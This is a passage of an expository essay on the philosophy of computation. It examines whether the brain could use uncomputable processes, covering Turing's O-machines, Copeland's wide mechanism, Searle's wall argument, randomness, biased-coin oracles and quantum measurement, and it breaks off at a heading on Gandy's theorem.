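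The Gödelian step concerns what an ideal mathematician could establish given unlimited time, so no list of solved problems bears on it, however long. For any sound AI system with a fixed program, there are true claims about halting that it will never establish, though the Riemann hypothesis was not among them. Gödel's disjunction leaves open whether people have such limits too.

AI systems bear on one of Penrose's supporting arguments. He thought it implausible that a mathematical ability could rest on an algorithm whose soundness nobody can see, and saw no good reason to expect machine learning to produce such an algorithm. Today's systems make mistakes, so they are not sound, but they are good at mathematics and nobody fully understands how they work. Their developers cannot tell from the training method whether a given answer is right, so they often check the proofs with a separate program.

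## Whether an uncomputable brain would still be a computer

If Penrose is right that the brain uses an uncomputable process, despite the faults in his arguments, then no Turing machine could reproduce everything the mind does. Copeland thinks computationalists could accept this and still say that the brain is a computer, because a computer need not be equivalent to a Turing machine. His main example comes from Turing.

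### Turing's O-machines

In his 1938 PhD thesis, Turing described a new kind of machine, the O-machine, which Copeland explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. An ordinary Turing machine has six basic operations, such as writing a symbol or changing state. An O-machine has at least one more, which returns the value of an uncomputable function. Turing called the component that does this an oracle and left open what might be inside it.

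If the oracle solves the halting problem, the machine uses it as follows:

1. It writes the number of a program, and an input for that program, on its tape, with a special marker symbol at each end.
2. It enters a "call" state, which passes whatever lies between the markers to the oracle.
3. The oracle puts the machine into one of two other states, depending on whether the program halts.
4. The machine carries on with its instructions, which can differ for the two states.

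In other respects an O-machine is an ordinary digital computer, with a finite program and discrete symbols. A single oracle also lets it compute many other uncomputable functions. For example, to find a busy beaver number, it could use the oracle to identify which machines with n states halt, run those until they stop, and output the length of the longest run.

Nobody knows how to build an oracle. Copeland points out that Turing did not explain in his 1936 paper how to build an ordinary Turing machine either, and once said that such a machine would have to be as big as the Albert Hall, before electronics made it practical. Copeland suggests that engineers may one day build O-machines, if nature contains a suitable process. But the comparison is generous to O-machines, because human clerks already carried out every basic operation of a Turing machine in 1936, whereas nobody has seen anything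 perform an oracle's step.

Real brains also have limited memory and limited lives. A Turing machine can imitate any digital device with a limited number of states by looking up its behaviour in a finite table. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland accepts this but doubts that it settles what the device is doing. Suppose a device correctly determines whether any program up to a million symbols long will halt. Some Turing machine contains the right table and gives the same answers, but there may be no way to fill in the table except by using the device. Copeland would say the device is best understood as computing an uncomputable function within limits, just as a laptop is a universal machine within limits.

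### Wide mechanism

Copeland complains that cognitive scientists usually consider only three positions on minds and computers. Two are in the left-hand column of this table, and the third is the view that no computing machine could simulate the brain. He adds the two in the right-hand column.

| | A Turing machine could simulate the brain | Only a more powerful machine could |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is a computer | Traditional computationalism | The brain is an O-machine or something similar |
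| The brain is not a computer | Searle's view | The brain is to an O-machine as the weather is to an ordinary computer |

Mechanism is the view that the mind is a machine. Copeland calls it narrow if it allows only machines that a Turing machine can simulate, and wide if it also allows machines that no Turing machine can simulate. An uncomputable process in the brain would refute narrow mechanism but not wide mechanism. It also might not refute functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, because the description of an O-machine doesn't specify its material.

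Copeland also thinks that an O-machine mind would escape the Chinese room, Searle's best-known argument against the sufficiency thesis. Searle imagines following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols and giving good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. He would be running a program for understanding Chinese, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The argument requires that a person can carry out every step of the program by hand, and nobody could carry out an oracle's step. Copeland is right about this, but it is hard to see why a component that answers halting questions would supply the understanding that the other steps lack.

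Penrose also rejects the O-machine brain. He holds that his Gödelian argument applies to O-machines almost unchanged, because the proof that no Turing machine solves the halting problem also works for machines with oracles. A machine with a halting oracle cannot compute which machines of its own kind halt. A stronger oracle could answer that question, but machines with the stronger oracle could not solve the halting problem for their own kind. Penrose admitted that this was "rather alarming", since it seemed to place the mind beyond every level of oracle. He suggested that human understanding might instead not match any particular oracle machine. Copeland replies that some uncomputable problems are easier than the halting problem, and that the argument also rules out machines with oracles for those. If Penrose's argument were sound, Copeland's wider theory would not save computationalism.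 But an argument that excludes every machine anyone can define probably has a false premise, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt the premise that we can be certain of our own soundness.

Piccinini distinguishes two ways a brain could fail to compute Turing-computable functions. It might compute uncomputable functions, as Copeland imagines, or it might not compute at all. He counts both as forms of wide mechanism, because the brain would be a mechanism either way. He thinks the second view fits well with theoretical neuroscience, where much of the most rigorous work explains what the brain does without appealing to computation. So if neuroscientists found an uncomputable process in the brain, they would still have to ask whether the brain was computing with it.

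### Whether the wider theory could be false

According to Copeland, a computing machine needs parts that can represent inputs and outputs, some basic operations, and a way to perform them in a set order and feed the results back in. This definition covers more than O-machines. One of his examples is a machine that tests whether two numbers are equal. It represents them as electric charges, reverses the sign of one charge, adds it to the other, and prints 1 if nothing is left and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine can do this for every pair of computable numbers, because two numbers that agree for a million digits may differ in the next. Copeland's machine is an idealisation, since it needs perfectly exact charges. But its operations need no intelligence, so he uses it as a counterexample to Dennett's argument.

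If any basic operation at all is allowed, then for every function on the whole numbers there is a machine that computes it, so "computable function" means no more than "function". Copeland considers this objection and replies that computability is always relative to a set of basic operations. Turing's six have no special status. Which functions a machine can compute with a given set is a real question, and the answers can be difficult theorems. The modest physical thesis is also a claim that could be true or false.

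That reply deals with the mathematical objection, but a similar objection about minds is harder to answer. Whatever a person does, we can define a machine whose only basic operation is to do exactly that. If every such machine is a computer, then the theory that people are computers cannot be wrong, and it explains nothing. Copeland's best reply is probably to insist on his definition of computation, which is essentially the repetition of basic operations, so a machine that does everything in one step hardly computes. He also allows that the brain might not be a computer even if an O-machine could simulate it. His theory can therefore be false, but we would have to show this by studying how the brain is organised, because learning that its outputs are uncomputable would not settle the question.

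### The steam-engine governor

The best-known example of a machine that works without computing is the governor, which any computer can simulate. The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew attention to it in 1995. The governor, usually credited to James Watt, keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

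A computer could control a steam engine's speed by repeatedly measuring it, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Watt's governor does not go through these steps. Instead, the engine's speed and the governor's arms continuously affect each other. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, add that a step-by-step governor would work much worse. According to Tonneau, van Gelder presented the governor as a machine without representations and suggested that cognition is more like it than like a digital computer.

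Some psychological models have this form. If you wag both index fingers slowly, you can keep them in step or make them alternate. As you speed up, alternating becomes unstable, until you can only keep them in step. When you slow down again, you can't alternate until you are below the speed at which alternating broke down. Scott Kelso and his coworkers predicted this behaviour with one equation for the relative timing of the two fingers. A computer can solve the equation, so the model doesn't threaten the computability thesis. But the model explains the pattern without using symbols or instructions, and if most psychological explanations turned out to be like this, the explanatory thesis would be in doubt.

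People disagree about whether the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. The philosopher William Bechtel argued in 1998 that it does, because engineers added the arms to turn the speed into something that could move a valve. His argument gave an admirer of van Gelder second thoughts, described in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015). If Bechtel is right, the governor looks like a very simple analog computer, which represents a quantity by another quantity instead of by digits.

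Another objection is that a Turing machine's steps have no particular duration, whereas brains and governors have to act at the right moment. Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, answers that the lack of duration is only a feature of how we describe computations. The time variable in a differential equation could be in seconds or years until someone specifies a scale, and we can specify one for a computer's steps too. Designers of real computers have to get the timing right. Piccinini still allows that what neurons do may be like the weather and digestion, which he does not count as computations in any interesting sense. He concludes that nobody can settle the matter without a better account of computation.

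Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, would still call much of what van Gelder had in mind "computation". They argue that Turing machines are a poor model of the mind because they take a fixed input, work alone and then stop. Many ordinary computer systems run indefinitely, respond to sensors and do several things at once. These features do not let a system compute any function that a Turing machine cannot, so minds could differ from Turing machines in all these ways without that being evidence against the computability thesis.

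### The wall that runs WordStar

An account of computation also has to avoid counting walls as computers. Searle notes that, on the usual textbook definition, a system runs a program if we can match its physical states to the program's states. He argues that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. If so, we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it runs a program, and the explanatory thesis is empty.

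Putnam gave a more exact argument of this kind. Suppose a program goes through states A, B, A, B in four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings are always affecting it. We can therefore define "A" as whatever states the rock is in during the first and third seconds, and "B" as whatever states it is in during the second and fourth. The rock has then also gone through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any sequence of states.

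Chalmers replies that the trick describes only what the rock happened to do. A computer that runs a program would also have behaved correctly if its input or starting state had been different. The program's states also usually have parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the machine. A machine with ten switches, for example, has 1,024 possible settings, and each must lead to the right next setting. There is no reason to expect a rock to satisfy all these conditions for any interesting program. So even if everything performs some computation, very few things perform the computations that matter for minds. Miłkowski, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, agrees that the theory becomes trivial only if everything performs every computation. He argues that if we could simply decide that an old computer is running new software, no one would need to buy a new computer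 to run it.

In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) similarly replies that an organ computes if an algorithm is a model of it in the right sense. The difficulty, he says, is separating standard models from contrived ones. The wall and the rock have only contrived models.

Searle accepts that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that nothing in physics makes a voltage or a molecule a symbol. We define carburettors by their physical effects, so nobody could make one out of pigeons, but a computer can be made of anything that someone is willing to treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that we decide to regard something as a computer and never discover that it is one. Miłkowski answers that a computational description can be false, like any other mathematical model in science. If such descriptions depend only on the observer, then so do the equations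 of physics. This is a good answer to the claim that any computational description is as good as any other, but it leaves open which true descriptions make something a computer.

### Maley's criteria

In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) tries to say what makes something a computer. We can use computability theory to work out what something can do once we know it is a computer, but not to determine whether it is one, just as we can't use number theory to find out how many clouds are in a photograph. Maley looked at what people have long agreed to call computing, including work with slide rules, analog machines and digital machines. In all these cases, a mechanism manipulates physical representations, and it responds to and changes only the properties that do the representing.

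For example, a digital computer may represent the number 86 as the binary digits 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and no volts for each 0. An analog computer may represent it as 86 volts. Changing the voltage in the right way is part of a computation in either machine, but warming the circuit or painting it red is not. Someone who rubs out the top half of "86" on a blackboard has changed a representation but has not computed anything.

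Maley's example from nature is a moth that bats hunt by sound. The moth's ear sends nerve impulses more often as the bat's calls get louder. The moth steers away from faint calls and responds to loud ones with sudden erratic movements, such as closing its wings completely. The impulse rate represents how near the bat is, and the moth's nerve circuits use it to select a manoeuvre. By Maley's criteria the moth computes, though much else that its nerve cells do, such as keeping themselves alive, is not computing.

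The explanatory thesis could then be refuted by showing that brains have no representations, or that their mechanisms respond to properties other than those that do the representing. Maley thinks the evidence favours the thesis, though he admits that neuroscientists mean different things by "representation". The meaning matters because if the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, as Bechtel argues, the governor also seems to satisfy the criteria, since the arms move the valve by means of that angle. Excluding the governor would require a stricter notion of representation. The philosopher Dewhurst argues that an objective account of computation has to reject the common view that computing requires representation.

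Maley's criteria do not mention Turing machines, so a brain mechanism that manipulated representations in an uncomputable way could satisfy them just as the moth does. They could therefore provide the theory Copeland needs, one that could turn out to be false but on which an uncomputable brain might still be a computer.

### An argument from agency

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands agree that a process isn't a computation just because a computer can model it, but they also doubt that computation can describe everything about the mind. They think that a living thing must respond consistently to survive, doing the same thing whenever it is in the same state and surroundings, and that any such regularity can be written as an algorithm. Even the schools of cognitive science that set out to oppose computationalism, such as enactivism, which treats thinking as part of a living body's interaction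 with its environment, describe mechanisms that a Turing machine could simulate.

If all mental processes are of this kind, they argue, nobody ever really decides anything, because each state produces the next. To choose its own future states, a mind would have to be free of the chain of causes, if only for an instant, or contain another chooser, which would need a chooser inside it too, and so on without end. They therefore conjecture that living things exploit some uncomputable physical process that disturbs the chain. The effect would have to be small, or the organism would fall apart. They doubt that organisms are anything like oracle machines. In their view, even asking whether minds are stronger or weaker than Turing machines wrongly assumes that all cognition is computation.

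Inferring computability from consistency repeats the Churchlands' mistake about rule-governed functions. A halting oracle is consistent but uncomputable, so a brain could be both too. An uncomputable process also would not obviously help with agency. If it followed a strict law, each state would still produce the next, and if it were random, the person would have no more control over it than over a coin toss.

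Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer some evidence from engineering. Researchers used simulated evolution to design a robot's control circuits directly on a chip. The circuits worked, but they got much worse when moved to another chip, or even to another part of the same one, because they depended on physical quirks of the part of the chip where they evolved. Algorithms based on a detailed analysis of the circuits failed to reproduce their behaviour. This shows that a physical device can be hard to model, but not that a sufficiently detailed simulation would fail. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think that a full account of the physics might explain the circuits.

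### Which theses would fall

Neuroscientists might discover that the brain uses something like a halting oracle to think. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) proposes that biological computation never exceeds Turing machines, but accepts that an uncomputable process in a neural network would disprove this if the process could be used to compute. Neuroscientists might instead discover that thought depends on something like the length of Ord's rod, an uncomputable quantity that answers no question anyone could choose in advance. Copeland's defence would then be much weaker, because it would be hard to call this quantity an oracle. A third possibility is that the brain works like the governor, which may not compute.

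| Discovery | Computability thesis | Explanatory thesis | Sufficiency thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harnessable uncomputable process that the brain uses to think | Falls | Falls if computers cannot outdo Turing machines; can survive on Copeland's wider view | Survives, but loses Chalmers's argument for it |
| An unharnessable uncomputable process that affects thought | Falls, unless the effect is only chance variation | Falls for the abilities that depend on the process | Survives, but loses Chalmers's argument for it |
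| A computable process that is not a computation and explains our abilities | Survives | Falls | Survives if minds depend only on the pattern of causes; falls if they are like digestion |

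## Whether randomness and quantum mechanics count against the thesis

The computability thesis makes an exception for chance variation. Without that exception, random processes would count against it, because randomness is enough to make a process uncomputable, even without an oracle.

### An endless run of coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the first n digits match a sequence chosen in advance is 1 in 2ⁿ, so the chance that the whole sequence matches is zero. We can list the computable sequences, because we can list the programs that print them, so the chance of matching at least one of them is a sum of zeros, which is zero. With probability one, then, the coin produces a sequence that no Turing machine could print.

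Pruss (2022) uses randomness to argue against the physical Church–Turing thesis. Pruss's function records, for each day, whether a fair coin would land heads if someone lived forever and tossed it daily. The argument assumes that there is a fact about how tosses that never happen would have landed. Church's 1940 proof that random sequences are uncomputable does not need this assumption. On Church's definition, a sequence of tosses is random only if no computable rule for choosing which tosses to bet on would improve a gambler's long-run odds. If a program could print the sequence, a gambler could run it first, bet on heads only where it printed heads, and win every bet.

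If a single neuron fired at random, the brain would do something that no Turing machine could be relied on to reproduce. Piccinini points out that we cannot pick out a Turing machine that will give the same outputs as a random process unless we already know all the outputs, and even then there is usually no such machine. A computer model can work out the courses a random system might take, but not which one it will take.

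In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain, provided that one could in principle predict the brain's behaviour by calculation. He acknowledged that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had denied that such predictions are possible even in theory, because of the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics. Chance events on the atomic scale can also have large effects. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He also noted that a small error in measuring the size of a nerve impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the predicted size of the impulse that leaves it.

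A computationalist could answer that a lifetime is finite, so a finite table could hold all its random events. Copeland and Shagrir accordingly count randomness against the bold thesis only if some physical system could produce random digits without limit, and they regard it as an open question whether any could. But appealing to a finite table is a poor defence of the computability thesis because, as with Copeland's limited halting device, nobody could fill in the table in advance.

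### Matching the probabilities

A better reply is to state more carefully what the machine has to reproduce. If the brain contains real chance events, a person returned to exactly the same state in exactly the same surroundings might act differently the second time. Requiring a machine to repeat the first performance would hold it to a standard that the person's own brain fails to meet. But the probability of each response would stay the same, so the thesis should require only that some Turing machine, supplied with fair coin tosses, would give each response with the same probability as the person.

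Turing had already described a digital computer "with a random element", whose instructions might include throwing a die and storing the result. He used the idea to answer the objection that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in discrete steps. His example was a differential analyser, a machine of the period that solved equations using continuously varying quantities. A digital computer can't predict exactly what the analyser will print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. A questioner who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

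A machine can make such choices with a fair coin even when the probabilities are not simple halves and quarters. To say "yes" one time in three, it can use the binary digits of one-third, which are 0.010101 and so on. It tosses the coin, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and stops at the first toss that differs from the corresponding digit of one-third. If the toss gave 0 where one-third has 1, the machine says "yes", and otherwise it says "no". This amounts to picking a random number between 0 and 1 and checking whether it is less than one-third, and it takes two tosses on average. The same method works for any probability whose digits a program can calculate, so the reply holds if the brain's responses have a computable distribution, a set of probabilities that a Turing machine can calculate to any desired precision.

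Case (2011), in *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality*, applies this idea to the whole universe. Physicists cannot use quantum theory to predict where each particle sent through a diffraction grating will land, but they can use it to calculate the pattern that many particles will form. Case assumes as a working hypothesis that the universe is discrete and that all its probabilities are computable. If so, everything in it, including a community of scientists, has computable expected behaviour, though people may never work out how to compute it. This argument parallels Chalmers's argument from computable physics, but allows for chance.

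Allowing for randomness weakens the computationalists' thesis, but the weaker version was already in use for reasons other than escaping a counterexample. Copeland and Shagrir mention a probabilistic version of the super-bold thesis, and theorists who study the speed of computation often use a Turing machine with coin tosses as their standard model of an ordinary computer. Programs also routinely use random numbers, so a brain that relied on chance events could still be a computer, and this would not count against the explanatory thesis.

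For most purposes the coin is unnecessary. In the radio talk, Turing suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, but added that neither was really needed, because one can design machines that seem random to anyone who does not know how they work. A machine that used the digits of π in place of a die would normally be impossible to tell from one with a random element, though a person who suspected π could check.

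### What a coin adds to a computer

The reply would be worthless if coin tosses let a machine compute functions that it could not compute otherwise, because the thesis would then allow uncomputable abilities. But Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and two coauthors proved in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that a coin whose bias is a computable number does not let a machine compute any new functions.

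The proof starts with a coin-tossing program that gives the right answer to every input with a probability of more than one-half. An ordinary program can imitate it without a coin by following every possible series of tosses as a separate branch. Whenever a branch halts with an answer, the program adds that branch's probability to the answer's running total. It prints the first answer whose total passes one-half. The right answer's total must eventually do so, and no wrong answer's total can reach one-half. The method is very slow, since thirty tosses make about a billion branches. The coin's bias has to be computable because the program must calculate each branch's probability.

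The theorem is consistent with the fact that a machine with a coin prints an uncomputable sequence with probability one, because the machine prints a different sequence on each run, and its chance of printing any uncomputable sequence chosen in advance is zero. In Ord's terms, coin tossing is not harnessable. Copeland and Shagrir disagree about what to call this. Copeland thinks that a digital computer with a random element, running without limit, would be a counterexample to both the modest and the bold thesis. Shagrir denies that such a machine computes the sequences it generates. If, as Piccinini requires, an observer should be able to define the function independently and repeat the process, then Shagrir is right, and no one could use the machine to answer a question that an ordinary computer could not.

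De Leeuw and his coauthors also considered coins with an uncomputable bias. A machine with such a coin can do exactly what a Turing machine could do if it were given the binary digits of the bias. If those digits contain the answers to an uncomputable problem, the coin acts as an oracle for that problem.

### Coins that answer halting questions

Suppose we number all programs and build a coin whose probability of landing heads, written in binary, has 1 as its nth digit after the point if program n halts and 0 if it does not. If programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and program 2 does not, the probability begins 0.1011, which puts it between 0.6875 and 0.75. Someone who tossed the coin many times and got heads about 72 per cent of the time could work out which of the first four programs halt.

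Each further answer takes more tosses than the last. After N tosses, the proportion of heads typically differs from the true bias by as much as 1/(2√N). The nth binary digit is worth 1/2ⁿ, so it takes 4ⁿ tosses to reduce the typical error to half that size. Near-certainty takes perhaps a hundred times as many, and even more if the proportion falls close to a value where the digit changes.

| Halting answers | Tosses needed, roughly | Time at a billion tosses a second |
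|---|---|---|
| 10 | a million | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 30 | 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 40 | 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

Ord and the physicist Tien Kieu studied these coins in *Using biased coins as oracles* (2004). They showed that a coin's bias can encode any oracle, so that a Turing machine with the right coin can compute whatever a machine with that oracle could, with as small a chance of error as one likes. They also showed that a series of coins with computable biases can replace the single coin with an exact uncomputable bias, provided that the biases approach the uncomputable value and no program can compute the whole series. Alternatively, one can draw the coin at random from a collection whose average bias is uncomputable.

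Uncomputable biases may be common, because if a bent coin has an exact bias, that bias is almost certainly uncomputable, like the distance a thrown ball travels. But such a coin is as useless for computing as Ord's mineral rod. Unless something set the bias to encode information, its digits are like the results of fair coin tosses, which by the 1956 theorem do not help to compute any function chosen in advance. A real coin also probably has no exact bias, because its edge wears down long before the trillionth toss.

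A neuron could likewise fire with an uncomputable probability, and no program would match it perfectly. But the mismatch need not matter. A neuron with a thousand chances to fire every second has about 2.5 trillion chances in eighty years. If a program stored the probability to ten decimal places, it would take millions of such lifetimes to notice the error.

Probabilities that vary with the question would be a much more serious problem for the thesis. Imagine a nerve cell that receives a program's number as input and fires with probability two-thirds if the program halts and one-third if it does not. No single firing would prove anything, but someone could ask the cell the same question a hundred times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases. Unlike the biased coin, this cell would be no slower to answer the fortieth question than the first.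 It would refute even the probabilistic version of the computability thesis, because no program could calculate its probabilities. So randomness doesn't count against the thesis as long as the probabilities are computable, and whether they are is a question for physics.

### Why quantum computers compute the same functions

Quantum mechanics is the main reason to think that nature contains real chance, and it is also the basis of quantum computers. Their elements, called qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Each possible reading has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of getting that reading. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel.

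For example, a standard operation takes a qubit that is certain to read 0 and gives 0 and 1 each an amplitude of 1/√2. Measuring the qubit now gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. But if the operation is repeated without a measurement in between, the two contributions to 0 add up to an amplitude of 1 and the two contributions to 1 cancel, so the qubit is certain to read 0 again. Tossing an ordinary coin a second time could never restore certainty in this way.

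An ordinary computer can simulate all of this by keeping a list of the amplitudes and doing the arithmetic on them. It can then work out the probability of each output to any accuracy and use coin tosses to pick an output with those probabilities. The difficulty is the length of the list, since three qubits have eight amplitudes, fifty have about a quadrillion, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A Turing machine can still finish the calculation, because it has no limit on time or memory.

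Deutsch (1985) made this point in the paper that introduced the universal quantum computer, *Quantum theory, the Church–Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. He wrote that such machines would have remarkable properties that no Turing machine could reproduce, but added, "These do not include the computation of non-recursive functions" (that is, uncomputable ones). They do include the ability to do certain tasks faster. Deutsch also held that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system that can actually exist. If he is right, and if the numbers that define the quantum computer's operations are computable, then the probabilities of how any such system will behave, including a brain, are computable.

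The condition on those numbers resembles the condition on biased coins. In 1997 Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang showed that a quantum computer could solve uncomputable problems if its operations could use arbitrary amplitudes with perfect precision, because someone could encode the answers in the digits of an amplitude. As with the coin, the machine would only read out what its builder had put in. Physicists have also proposed quantum measurements and algorithms that would go beyond Turing machines without encoding answers in this way, but whether physics allows them is a separate question.

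Even if neurons carried out quantum computations, which is controversial, that would not refute the computability thesis. It would affect estimates of how long an ordinary computer would need to simulate a brain.

### Whether quantum outcomes must be uncomputable

The coin argument shows that a random sequence is uncomputable with probability one, but it remains logically possible for the sequence to be computable. Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil, in *Quantum Randomness and Value Indefiniteness* (2008), argued that the sequences produced by some quantum measurements are certain to be uncomputable.

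They start from a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. For some quantum particles, an experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question about any direction in space, and if the questions concern three directions at right angles to one another, exactly one answer is "yes". Kochen and Specker found a finite set of directions for which no assignment of answers gives exactly one "yes" to every such trio. So either some questions have no definite answer before the measurement, or the answer depends on which other questions the experimenter asks at the same time. In later work with Alastair Abbott, Calude and Svozil assumed that answers do not depend on the other questions and identified particular measurements that have no definite answer beforehand.

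Calude and Svozil then argue that no program can print the sequence of results an experimenter would get by repeating such a measurement forever. If a program could, it would determine each result before the experimenter got it, so the result would have had a definite value beforehand, which contradicts the previous step.

The doubtful step is from the existence of a program to a definite value. If a fair coin landed heads every time, a very short program would print the results, but they need not have been fixed in advance. The match would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. Unless we had a reason to expect the program to keep succeeding, we could infer nothing about the particle from the program's existence. So the argument makes it more plausible that quantum randomness is real, but it may show only that the outcomes are uncomputable with probability one, not with certainty. A defender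 of the computability thesis can accept either conclusion, since both concern individual outcomes and not their probabilities.

In 2010, Calude, Michael Dinneen, Monica Dumitrescu and Svozil looked for signs of uncomputability in actual data. They took ten strings of about 4.3 billion binary digits from each of several sources: a commercial quantum device, a quantum device in a Vienna laboratory, the random-number programs in the mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica, and the digits of π. Some tests checked whether short patterns of digits occurred equally often. Another used the strings to look for evidence that certain large numbers are not prime, which strictly random strings should in theory do especially reliably. The researchers found statistical differences between the quantum and the computed strings and presented these as evidence of uncomputability. But a device that produced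 slightly more 0s than 1s would also cause such differences, and a computable sequence can have this bias or lack it.

In 2019, Abbott, Calude, Dinneen and Nan Huang made a second attempt, using a superconducting device built to perform the kind of measurement the Kochen–Specker argument applies to. They compared its output with that of several random-number programs and found no strong advantage for the quantum sequences, though some results were ambiguous. This is not evidence that the quantum sequences are computable, because good random-number programs are designed to pass statistical tests and every finite string is computable.

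### Bell correlations

Experiments on pairs of particles provide a stronger argument. They can be described as a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, are far apart. In each round, each player receives a question, 0 or 1, chosen at random, and must answer 0 or 1 before any signal could pass between them. They win if their answers are the same, except when both questions are 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. Whatever they plan beforehand, they can't expect to win more than 75 per cent of rounds. But if they share pairs of suitably entangled particles and base their answers on measurements of them, quantum mechanics predicts that they can win about 85 per cent. The physicist John Bell discovered in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts correlations of this kind.

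In 2015 a group in Delft played a version of this game with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and won 196 of 245 rounds, or 80 per cent. Players limited to advance planning would have had about a 4 per cent chance of doing so well. Photon experiments that year made luck a far less likely explanation.

One could still claim that the particles follow a fixed rule, and that their answers only look random, as the digits of π do. Since advance planning cannot win so often, in some rounds the rule must make one player's answer depend on the other's question. Ariel Bendersky, Gabriel Senno and colleagues (2017) worked out what follows if the rule is also computable, in *Nonsignaling Deterministic Models for Nonlocal Correlations have to be Uncomputable*. Their argument runs roughly like this:

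1. Alice and Bob play many rounds and keep a record of questions and answers.
2. They go through a list of all programs, running each for a limited time on the past rounds, and discard any that disagrees with the record or takes too long.
3. They use the first program that survives to predict later rounds, and move on to the next whenever it makes a mistake. After a finite number of mistakes they arrive at one that keeps predicting correctly.
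4. They find a future round in which Bob's answer will depend on Alice's question. Alice now picks her question deliberately, and Bob reads her choice from his own answer.

Alice has thus sent Bob a message faster than light, which physicists believe to be impossible. So if the particles follow a fixed rule, the rule is not computable. This argument works only if Alice and Bob know some upper limit on how long the rule takes to compute. Without one, they might wait forever for a program that never answers, and there is no general method for identifying an arbitrary computable function from its values. But it would be odd if only people's ignorance of how long a program takes to run prevented faster-than-light messages.

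Engineers now use the same correlations to produce random numbers that the public can check. In *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, Gautam Kavuri and colleagues (2025) describe a service that publishes 512 random digits at a time, extracted from measurements on entangled photons. It succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first forty days. Assuming that signals cannot travel faster than light, nobody could have predicted the digits. Unpredictability is a weaker property than uncomputability, but people can certify it for a finite string.

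### How the interpretation of quantum mechanics matters

Physicists agree on how to calculate quantum probabilities but disagree about what happens during a measurement. The coin-toss objection to the thesis is stronger on some of the main accounts of measurement than on others.

| Account | What happens in a measurement | Could a program print an endless record of the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | One outcome occurs by chance | No, with probability one |
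| Many worlds | Every outcome occurs, each in a separate branch of the world | It could compute all the branches together, but not the record in a typical branch |
| Bohm's theory | The exact positions of particles, which nobody can fully know, determine the outcome | Only if the starting positions were computable |
| Superdeterminism | The distant past determines both the outcome and the experimenter's choice of measurement | Possibly |

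In the many-worlds account, which Deutsch favours, the equation that governs the whole set of branches involves no chance, so if the equation and the starting state are computable, a program could simulate everything that happens. Yet a person in one of the branches will almost certainly see an uncomputable sequence of results. Both can be true because a whole can be simpler than its parts. A short program can print every possible series of a thousand coin tosses, even though most of those series have no description much shorter than themselves. On this account, an uncomputable record in one person's brain would not mean that anything uncomputable was going on in the universe.

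The laws of Bohm's theory also involve no chance, and the apparent randomness comes from the particles' starting positions. An endless series of measurements gradually reveals more digits of those positions. Bendersky and colleagues' result implies that the positions are uncomputable if nobody can ever use them to send signals. The uncomputable element would then resemble the length of Ord's rod, a quantity that is there from the start and doesn't give the answer to any question.

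Superdeterminism, which the physicist Gerard 't Hooft has defended, avoids that result by denying that Alice could have picked a different question. Everything, including her choice, might then be the output of one computable process, and the coin-toss objection would fail because nothing would be truly random. Few physicists accept this, since it requires past causes to have coordinated the state of the particles with the choice of measurement, however the experimenter makes that choice.

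All four accounts give the same probabilities for ordinary experiments, or very nearly the same in the case of some collapse theories. If those probabilities are computable, a Turing machine with a coin could match a quantum brain equally well whichever account is true. Penrose thinks the probabilities are an incomplete description, because collapse follows an uncomputable law that physicists have yet to discover and is not random at all.

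## Whether the known laws of physics allow an uncomputable process

Penrose appeals to an undiscovered law because most physicists think the known laws are computable. Two arguments support their view. One is a theorem that machines can compute only what a Turing machine can if their parts are not too small and their signals not too fast. The other is that proposals for hypercomputers usually assume an uncomputable element from the start.

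### Gandy's theorem

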